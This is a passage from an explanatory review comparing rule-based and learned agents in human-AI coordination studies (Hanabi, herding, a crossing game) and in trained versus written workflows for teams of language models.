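Lin and colleagues assume that the other agents already have established rules for judging one another and don't change them. A selfish agent cooperates here because the group rewards it for doing so. If its partners ignored ratings, or if nobody could see how it had behaved, the same self-interest would lead it to keep its points.

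## Which kind of agent people coordinate with better

People are the most important partners that a designer doesn't train. Only a few experiments have tested both hand-coded and learned agents with people, and they measured different things. A team can score well even if the person dislikes the agent, and an agent can behave much like a person without helping the team.

### SmartBot and Other-Play

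The first direct comparison used two-player Hanabi. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, began by collecting the scores that earlier agents had achieved with people. Two hand-coded agents had averaged about 15 points out of 25, a self-play agent 9.2, and an agent trained with Other-Play 15.8. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues developed, shuffles interchangeable labels such as card colours during training, so that agents can't build a convention on any particular colour.

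These scores came from separate experiments. Hundreds of people played with the hand-coded agents, but far fewer played with the Other-Play agent, and only on two different deals. A gap of less than a point therefore means little. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives 17 points as the average for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live. This figure is also uncertain, because Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game when they can no longer get a perfect score.

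Siu and colleagues chose the Other-Play agent and SmartBot for their own experiment. SmartBot had the highest self-play score of any hand-coded agent at the time and uses common human conventions. The 29 participants played a practice game and then three games with each agent. They didn't know which agent was which, and the order of the agents varied.

Team scores did not differ significantly between SmartBot and Other-Play, but people's opinions of them did. At the end, participants compared the agents on eight questions, and seven of the answers favoured SmartBot. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. Neither agent was clearly favoured on the remaining question, about mental workload. Some comments suggested that Other-Play took little effort because participants had given up on working with it. One participant said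 of a hint, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored much higher with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three chose the strongest preference for SmartBot that the scale allowed. One of them scored a total of 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 in three with SmartBot.

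The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the other ten did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players rely on conventions, and Other-Play was prepared only for partners trained in a similar way. For example, some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. This signal works the same way for every colour, so shuffling the colours during training doesn't stop agents from learning it. A person has no way to guess what it means.

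### A larger study with more agents

The 2021 study compared one rule-based agent, SmartBot, with one learned agent, Other-Play, so it couldn't separate the effect of rules from the other differences between them. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Three agents were rule-based, including one that moved at random, and five were learned. Each person played four games with each of two agents, including one practice game per agent. After playing with an agent, participants rated it on six statements on topics such as teamwork, trust and predictability, for a total of up to 35 points.

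This time, participants gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar ratings. The difference in participants' experience may explain why the earlier preference didn't reappear. Less experienced players had rated the two agents about equally in 2021, and most of the new participants came from a university's general pool of volunteers.

Agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. An agent trained with the first version of this method relies almost entirely on the literal meaning of hints, so a person can follow it without knowing any private code. These agents learned from the game's reward, so people can like a learned partner at least as much as a rule-based one.

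Siu and colleagues also looked for measurements that could predict these ratings before an agent meets anyone. The table gives some of the correlations, leaving out the random agent:

| Measurement | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same type (learned agents only) | 0.23 |
| Score in the games with people | 0.20 |
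| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with agents of other types | 0.05 |

The team's score with a person was only weakly correlated with the person's opinion of the agent. The last row matters for the many studies that use cross-play as a substitute for human partners. Other-Play and another learned agent, Any-Play, had the highest average scores with other types of agent, at 16.4 and 16.1, but people gave both low ratings. The correlations are based on only seven agents, so adding a few more could easily change the exact values.

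Obvious mistakes annoyed people more reliably. Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, 43 per cent of the time the card was already known to be unplayable. Agents that more often discarded a card known to be playable also had lower ratings. A programmer can forbid each of these moves with one rule, and could use the same two rules to filter a learned agent's moves.

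### Herding with rules and with rewards

*A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, November 2026) compares rule-based agents with agents trained in two different ways in a herding game. A person and an artificial agent have to drive three to five cows into a circle in the middle of a walled field. The cows stand still until a herder comes within 10 metres, then move away, so a herder has to get behind a cow to push it towards the circle.

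The same steering program moved all the artificial agents, so they differed only in how they chose the next cow. One agent used three rules taken from observations of people herding alone:

1. Start with the cow whose direction from the centre of the field is closest to the herder's own.
2. After bringing in a cow, choose the next one in the same way from the herder's new position.
3. If two cows are within 20 degrees of each other as seen from the centre, go to the farther one first and collect the nearer one on the way back.

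These rules had correctly predicted the order in which people chose cows in about 79 per cent of earlier games with one herder and three cows. For games with two herders, the researchers adapted the rules to favour cows that were close to the agent and far from the other herder.

The other two agents learned from this reward, where N is the number of cows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each time step | −0.0001 |
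| A cow enters the circle | 0.6/N |
| A cow escapes from the circle | −1.2/N |

With three cows, bringing one in earns 0.2 points and letting it escape loses 0.4, so an agent can't gain by repeatedly releasing and recapturing a cow. The time penalty encourages it to finish quickly, but nothing in the reward concerns its partner or which cow a person would choose.

Both agents trained for 150 million steps with the same learning algorithm and neural networks of the same size. One trained in self-play and the other with the rule-based agent, so the second could pick up human habits only by adapting to a partner that had them. The researchers kept the two best agents from each kind of training.

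Of the 71 students who took part, 62 provided usable data. The researchers assigned 22 to the rule-based agent and 20 to each of the learned types. Each student played 24 games with the same type of agent, and the last 18 counted.

### Two measures of likeness to people

bin Kamruddin and colleagues compared every herder with 21 people who had played the same games in human pairs. The first measure, decision overlap, concerns the choice of cows. A sequence of zeros and ones records which cows a herder is driving at each moment. A method called dynamic time warping stretches or compresses two sequences to line them up as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. If this total is DTW(i, j) for herders i and j, and their sequences have lengths Tᵢ and Tⱼ, the overlap is:

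D(i, j) = 1 − DTW(i, j) / (Tᵢ × Tⱼ)

A herder's score is the average overlap with the 21 people. Choosing the same cows in the same order gives a high score even if one herder is slower.

For the second measure, trajectory overlap, the researchers divided the field into cells and marked those that the human pairs had used often. The score is higher when more of a herder's path lies in the marked cells. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

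The rule-based agent was the most like the human players, as this table of differences in average scores shows:

| Measure | Rules minus training beside the rules | Rules minus self-play | Training beside the rules minus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision overlap, three cows | 0.014 | 0.022 | Not significant |
| Decision overlap, four cows | Not significant | 0.023 | Not significant |
| Decision overlap, five cows | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
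| Trajectory overlap, all games | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.049 |

These scores measure similarity to human pairs, not team success. The researchers did not compare how quickly the teams finished or ask which agent people liked. The result also follows partly from the design, because the rules came from human herding. An agent that chose cows differently from a person might save time by taking the ones its partner would leave until last.

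The agent that participants played with showed no overall effect on which cows they chose or the routes they took. The one difference was in games with five cows, where people paired with the rule-based agent scored 0.052 higher on decision overlap than those paired with the agent trained beside the rules. People paired with the self-play agent did not differ significantly from either group, although they should have been the least typical if a more humanlike agent made people behave more naturally. bin Kamruddin and colleagues speculate that people may have left more of the choices to the agent trained beside the rules because it seemed capable.

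Standard questionnaires could add people's opinions to such experiments. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces one scale for how cooperative a partner seems during a task and another for the feeling of being a team. The paper tests the scales in three studies with 409 people, one of which used a cooperative card game. Each scale also has a version for human partners, so researchers could ask people the same questions about a script, a trained network and another person.

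### Social norms at a crossing

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) did measure team success. In its game, a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing, and each player can only speed up, slow down or hold a steady speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gains 50. After a collision, the car's score is −100 and the pedestrian's is −150.

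If the car accelerates for one second and crosses first while the pedestrian keeps a steady speed, the car scores about 83 and the pedestrian 50. Their total is about 133, compared with −250 for a collision. The players therefore do best if they settle quickly on who goes first.

The researchers recorded 3,456 games between people, with 96 participants in groups of three. In each round, two members of a group played each other while the third played a hand-coded agent, which could be yielding, neutral or aggressive. Once both players were near the crossing, the agent committed to going or giving way. Participants couldn't reliably tell it from a person, and their average scores with it didn't differ significantly from their scores with people. A simple script can therefore be an adequate partner in this game, although the researchers didn't compare it with a learned agent in that experiment.

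By comparing good and bad games between people, Yang and colleagues identified three norms. The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. A neural network estimates the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the car goes first and that they collide. The uncertainty at each moment is the entropy of these probabilities:

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all three outcomes are equally likely, h is 1.58. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, h is 0.57. The researchers add up h over the game and treat a total above 5.27 as a sign of deadlock.

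The second norm is that one player should press ahead while the other gives way. Each player has an angle θ = arctan(r_other / r_self), where r_self depends on the player's own speed and r_other on the other player's speed. A car with r_self = 3 and r_other = 1 has an angle of 18 degrees. A pedestrian with the opposite values has an angle of 72 degrees, so the two angles sum to 90. A sum well below 90 means both are pushing ahead, and a sum well above 90 means both are holding back.

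The third norm is that the player with the advantage should usually go first. A player can have an advantage because of its starting position or speed, and the car also has one because it has less to lose in a collision.

### Norms as prompts and as rewards

Yang and colleagues wrote these norms into a prompt for language models. In simplified form, it gave the following advice:

1. If the outcome has been uncertain for too long, act decisively.
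2. If both players are holding back early in the game, speed up. If both are pushing ahead later on, slow down.
3. At the start, accelerate if you have an advantage and otherwise keep your speed. Later, be more assertive as the car and more cautious as the pedestrian.

The language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained four small neural networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a different prompt to the model for each network. The first prompt included the norms, and the second contained only a description of the game. The third instructed the model to predict the other player's next move, and the fourth instructed it to fear collisions more than it wanted to win.

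A new group of 24 people played 72 games each, divided equally among the four networks, and believed they were playing with one another. The agent with the norms did best:

| Compared with | Agent's own score | Total for both players |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | About 2.5 times as high | Almost 4 times as high |
| Prompt to predict the other player | 9% higher | 51% higher |
| Prompt to fear collisions | 11% higher | 12% higher |
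| Games between people | 24% higher | 43% higher |

The people it played with averaged 68 points, more than with any other agent, so it did not succeed by making its partners do worse. But by these figures, the agent prompted to fear collisions also beat human pairs by about 28 per cent in total score, so a single general instruction gave much of the benefit.

In a separate experiment without people, Yang and colleagues turned the norms into rewards. They trained one agent with a task-only reward, which was based on its own score and included smaller rewards for progress and a penalty for collision risk. The other agent's reward was:

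r_norms = r_task + 0.010 ΔW/100 − 0.010 max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 |S − 90|/90

Here ΔW is the change in both players' expected total score, E is the total uncertainty so far, and S is the sum of the players' angles. For example, if both players push ahead and S falls to 45 degrees, the last term makes the agent lose 0.01 points at that step.

During training, the predicted probability of a collision settled at about 0.15 for the task-only agent and 0.05 for the agent with norms in its reward. The researchers then ran a tournament between ten policies, with 1,000 games per pairing. The agent with norms had the highest score for itself and the highest total, and the network based on the norms prompt had similar results. The task-only agent scored fairly well for itself, but its partners did much worse.

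This experiment shows that a reward can produce good coordination in the game, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the norms. Unlike the first agent, the second was also rewarded for its partner's expected score, and its penalty for collision risk was twice as large. An agent rewarded for the joint score without the other two norm terms would have been a useful comparison. The third norm had no term of its own, although both rewards accounted for the unequal collision penalties.

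### Rules or the knowledge in them

Rule-based agents may have done well with people because rules make an agent predictable. Alternatively, the rules may have worked because they contained human knowledge that the rewards lacked.

SmartBot's high ratings for reliability in 2021 fit the first explanation, but also the second, because its rules include human conventions. Rules alone are not enough, since the hat-guessing strategies for Hanabi are completely regular, yet nobody can follow them without knowing the code. The popularity of the off-belief agents also shows that people can find a neural network easy to work with.

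The herding study gives some direct support to the second explanation. Its two learned agents had the same reward and type of network, but the one that trained with a humanlike partner made more humanlike choices. In the crossing game, all four agents that people met were neural networks of the same design, and only the prompts behind them differed. Written knowledge about coordination improved the scores even though no written rule determined the moves during play.

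A reward can also contain knowledge taken from people. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, sorted recordings of human pairs in Overcooked into groups with similar strategies. For each group, they inferred a reward that would explain the recorded play, with weights on six events such as picking up a dish or serving a soup. They then trained one policy for each reward. During a game, their agent gave more weight to the policies that best predicted the person's recent moves.

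In a study with 125 people, this agent served more soups in Cramped Room and Forced Coordination than an agent trained with a single model of human play. The difference was not significant in the other three kitchens. People clearly preferred this agent in Forced Coordination but preferred the single-model agent in Coordination Ring. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the different rewards may have led to much the same behaviour in some kitchens. Both agents had learned from human data, so the result shows the value of separating people's strategies rather than the value of using human data.

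Recordings of people are not always a good source of this knowledge. Yang and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the human players at the crossing, and none did as well in their tournament as the network based on the norms. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because the best games didn't show how to recover from a bad start. Chirra and colleagues combined written conventions with training, and their hybrid agents scored highest with Hanabi bots trained on human games.

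An agent can also do well with people without being given their habits. Neither off-belief learning nor Hidden-Utility Self-Play uses records of human play. Off-belief learning prevents private codes. Hidden-Utility Self-Play gives its agent practice with many kinds of partner, and people preferred that agent in four of five kitchens. The rules in the other studies may therefore have been one of several ways to avoid behaviour that only a training partner would understand.

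None of these experiments built the same human knowledge into both a script and a reward and then tested both agents with people. In the herding game, researchers could do this by rewarding a learner for choosing the cow that the three rules specify. If people worked equally well with both agents, the knowledge would matter more than whether it was supplied as a script or a reward.

The answer may also depend on how hard the task is. bin Kamruddin and colleagues note that finding rules like theirs often requires extensive analysis of human play, and that learning may be more practical when people's decisions are hard to describe. They are now studying games with up to 12 cows and three herders, which will show whether three rules are still enough.

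## Written workflows and trained coordination in teams of language models

Developers also build teams in which every member is a language model. One agent may search the web, another write code and a third check the result. Each can already do its own job fairly well, so the designer mainly has to decide who does what, in which order, and what each agent sees. The designer can write these decisions into a fixed procedure or train the agents to make them.

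### A workflow with a coder and a tester

A written workflow has fixed roles, an order of steps, and rules for passing work on. In LangGraph, a framework for building teams of language models, developers define the agents and the routes between them as a graph. According to VentureBeat, LangGraph's maker compares this to a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and has rules for moving between them.

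Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, use a workflow with two agents, a coder and a tester. In simplified form, it has five rules:

1. Give the problem to both agents. The coder writes a program and the tester writes tests for it.
2. Run the program on the tests.
3. If the program passes, submit it.
4. If it fails and fewer than four rounds have passed, show both agents the program and the tests, ask them to revise their work, and return to step 2.
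5. Otherwise, submit the latest program.

The same workflow can handle any programming problem, but most of it has to change for a new kind of task. For maths problems, Zhao and colleagues replaced the two roles with one agent that reasons to an answer and another that writes and runs code to find it. The two stop when their answers agree. For puzzles on a grid, one agent uses tools to plan the moves, and the other checks the plan and carries it out. Each time, the designer has to change the instructions for each role, the information that passes between them and the test for stopping, while the loop and the limit on rounds stay the same.

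A designer can build an expert's working method into a fixed workflow, with branches for situations the expert would expect. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse tables of data, points out that such a workflow can't adjust to surprises in the data or to errors outside its recovery rules. A scripted cook has the same weakness.

### Learning to cooperate with a varied pool

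Researchers at Google have proposed using training to avoid this inflexibility. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents to cooperate without giving them any rules for cooperating. The agents were small neural networks, not language models as VentureBeat describes them, and they played only a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earned 1 point each, two defectors earned nothing, and a lone defector earned 2 points while its partner lost 1.

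An agent plays half of its training games with another learning agent and half with a scripted player. Five numbers define each scripted player: its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For example, a player that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move has the numbers 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Drawing five random numbers creates a new partner without any training, so scripts can be as easy to vary as rewards when a few numbers describe the whole policy.

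The agents have to work out what kind of partner they have from its moves. Their training method, Predictive Policy Improvement, has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on records of past games to predict the next move, outcome and reward. The first records come from 200,000 games between scripted players.
2. In each round of a new game, use the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move, and estimate how many points the move will bring.
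3. Make moves with higher estimates more likely.
4. After 20,000 games, add them to the records, train a new network on everything so far, and repeat.

The third step uses this formula, where x is the game so far, p is the network's predicted probability of move a, and Q is the estimated number of points:

π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) exp(βQ(x, a)), with β = 0.01

Suppose the network gives cooperation and defection a probability of 0.5 each, and cooperating earns 10 more points in the simulations. The probability of cooperating rises only to about 0.525. But the next network learns from games that include this slightly better play, and the process runs for 30 phases.

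Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, and so did agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. Both kinds went back to mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the scripted players or told the agents at the start of each game who their partner was.

Further experiments help explain why. An agent that practises with varied scripts learns to adapt to its partner during a game, which makes it exploitable. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to get it to cooperate while taking the larger share of the points for itself. Two of these exploiters then pushed each other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect. An agent that is given its partner's identity doesn't need to adapt to the partner's moves, so the partner can't influence it this way. Baker's agents, which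 were unsure how much reward they shared, also learned to reciprocate only when they were uncertain about their partners.

The results were less stable with the standard method. When two exploiters trained that way met, they became more cooperative at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection.

Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that rigid state machines work adequately in narrow domains but can fail to scale to broader ones. He suggests that developers complement existing frameworks by training language models with a similarly varied pool. The experiments don't test that suggestion. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no work to divide or pass on, so learning to cooperate in it doesn't teach an agent when to call a tester.

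### Training a lead model to divide the work

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Moonshot AI, describes a lead model that can create helpers, give each one a task and run them at the same time. The lead model learns from rewards when to do this and how to split the work.

Only the lead model learns. Its helpers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which helpers did well. Freezing the helpers also makes training more stable, since they don't change while the lead model learns about them.

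The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

| Term | What earns the reward | Failure the term should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| r_perf | A good final result | – |
| r_parallel | Creating helpers | "Serial collapse": the lead model does everything itself |
| r_finish | Helpers completing their tasks | "Spurious parallelism": the lead model creates many helpers without dividing the task sensibly |

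The first bonus encourages delegation by rewarding a model for creating helpers, but the model can collect it by creating helpers that achieve nothing. The second bonus is needed partly for this reason. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

Moonshot's researchers also limit how long a task may take, counting the steps that can't happen at the same time:

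Critical steps = Σ over stages of (lead model's steps + steps of the slowest helper)

Suppose the lead model uses one step to hand out 30 steps of work. If three helpers take 10 steps each, the total is 1 + 10 = 11. If one helper takes 26 steps and the others take two each, the total is 27, only slightly fewer than the 30 steps needed by one model working alone. Extra helpers don't reduce the total unless they shorten the longest task, so this limit favours an even division over a large team.

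The training tasks also encourage delegation, although the instructions never tell the model to use helpers. Many tasks involve searching numerous sources or reading long documents, and are hard for one agent to finish within the step limit.

The resulting team scored higher than the same model working alone:

| Test | Single agent | Lead model with helpers |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp: finding facts that take many steps to track down | 60.6% | 78.4% |
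| WideSearch: collecting many items of information | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The team also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

These gains combine the effect of having helpers with the effect of training the lead model. The report gives no results for the same helpers under a written workflow or an untrained lead model. Part of the gain on BrowseComp can also be explained by the limited size of a model's context window. A long search fills the window, and helpers relieve this by returning only their results. When the single agent could discard old material, it scored 74.9 per cent, only 3.5 points below the system with helpers.

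An outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), found that Kimi K2.5 ran more helpers at once than any other model tested, but saved no more time by doing so than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Other researchers would find it hard to investigate why, because Moonshot hasn't published enough detail to reproduce Kimi's training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

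*E³-Orch* (2026) trains a lead model with rewards for the result, the cost and the completeness of the plan. It performed best among the methods compared on seven sets of tasks, and it did better with a larger pool of helpers.

### The same workflow before and after training

Two studies come closer to a fair comparison by measuring how much training adds to written workflows. Both keep the written roles and order of steps and train the agents to act within them.

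Zhao and colleagues did this with the coder and tester and their other pairs. Each agent's reward combined the team's success with its own. The tester, for example, earned points when a program known to be correct passed its tests. By itself, that rule would also reward tests too easy to catch any mistakes, so the team's reward matters as well. The table shows success rates for the model Qwen3-8B, with a separately trained version for each role:

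| Task | One agent, untrained | One agent, trained | Written workflow, untrained | Written workflow, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 98.0 |
| Planning a path on a grid | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 15.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 57.0 |
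| OlympiadBench (maths) | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.6 |

The untrained workflow beat the trained single agent on every task in the table. Training the team then made a very large difference on the puzzles but almost none on CodeContests and OlympiadBench.

In path planning with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, two agents that had trained separately solved 16 per cent of the problems as a team, compared with 96 per cent for two that had trained together. In the pair trained together, one agent had learned to write correct search programs, and the other to check their output and fix the list of moves. When the researchers swapped these agents' roles, success fell to 6 per cent.

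Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, added an important control. They trained a model to solve problems alone and then placed it in every role of the written workflow. This model had learned maths but nothing about teamwork, so all the coordination came from the workflow. They tested three workflows:

- Revision: one agent answers, and another accepts the answer or sends it back, for up to three attempts.
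- Voting: three agents answer separately, and a fourth chooses or combines their answers.
- Planner and workers: one agent makes a plan, three write solutions, and another writes the final answer.

The percentages of maths problems solved with Qwen3-4B, the largest model in the study, were:

| Workflow | Untrained | Trained as a team | Trained alone, then placed in the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
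| Revision | 48.2 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| Voting | 53.0 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Planner and workers | 54.8 | 67.9 | 76.1 |

Team training improved all three workflows, but training the model on its own worked better in two of them. If team training had been compared only with the untrained workflow, the gains would have looked like better teamwork, when they came mostly from the model getting better at maths.

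Revision was the exception. The trained evaluator mainly sent back answers that had been cut off at the length limit, and with the two larger models, a fixed rule to retry every cut-off answer did about as well as the evaluator. A single trained model with three times the length limit solved 76.3 per cent of the problems while producing less than half as much text as the revision team.

The two studies reach different conclusions about separate training, probably because they use different tasks. Each agent in the maths workflows can solve a whole problem alone, whereas the path-planning agents do different jobs and depend on each other's output. Zeng and colleagues suggest that joint training can help when agents respond to each other over several turns. They trained each combination only once, with small models and no tools, so larger teams doing longer tasks may behave differently. Neither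 study paired a trained agent with partners from a separately trained team, so the results provide little evidence about how trained agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

### A new workflow for each question

A lead model can also write the workflow itself. In *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the lead model either answers a question directly or writes a short program that assigns tasks to helpers, runs some of them in parallel and passes on the results. If the results are unsatisfactory, it can write another program.

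The lead model learns from examples instead of a reward. A stronger model wrote workflows, and the researchers trained the lead model on 2,257 that led to correct answers. They then continued training on 712 of these, leaving out workflows with any of three faults: presenting an unsupported claim to helpers as fact, steering a checker towards the expected answer, or failing to pass on information that a later helper needed. A reward for correct answers alone wouldn't penalise these faults when the answer was right.

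All the systems in this table use the model Qwen3.5-27B. The fixed workflows came from an earlier automated search on other sets of problems, and had no web search:

| System | 488 maths and science questions | 200 questions that require finding facts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 81.4% | 47.5% |
| Fixed workflows | 88.5% | 47.0% |
| Untrained lead model, always using helpers | 73.6% | 81.5% |
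| Trained lead model, always using helpers | 90.0% | 83.5% |

On the maths and science questions, an untrained lead model with helpers did worse than a single agent. Training reversed this, but the trained lead model beat the fixed workflows by only 1.5 percentage points. Its much larger advantage on the other questions came mostly from web search, since a single untrained agent with web search scored 77.5 per cent. Training also taught the lead model when to work alone. When it could choose, it answered 47 per cent of all the questions without helpers and lost almost no accuracy.

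Writing a new workflow for every question costs more than reusing one. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) uses learning to produce a fixed workflow that can be reused, in one version as a Python program, much as coding agents write policies for games. The learned workflows outperformed hand-engineered ones, with a few exceptions. Fixed workflows also cost less to run than agents that choose each step as they go.
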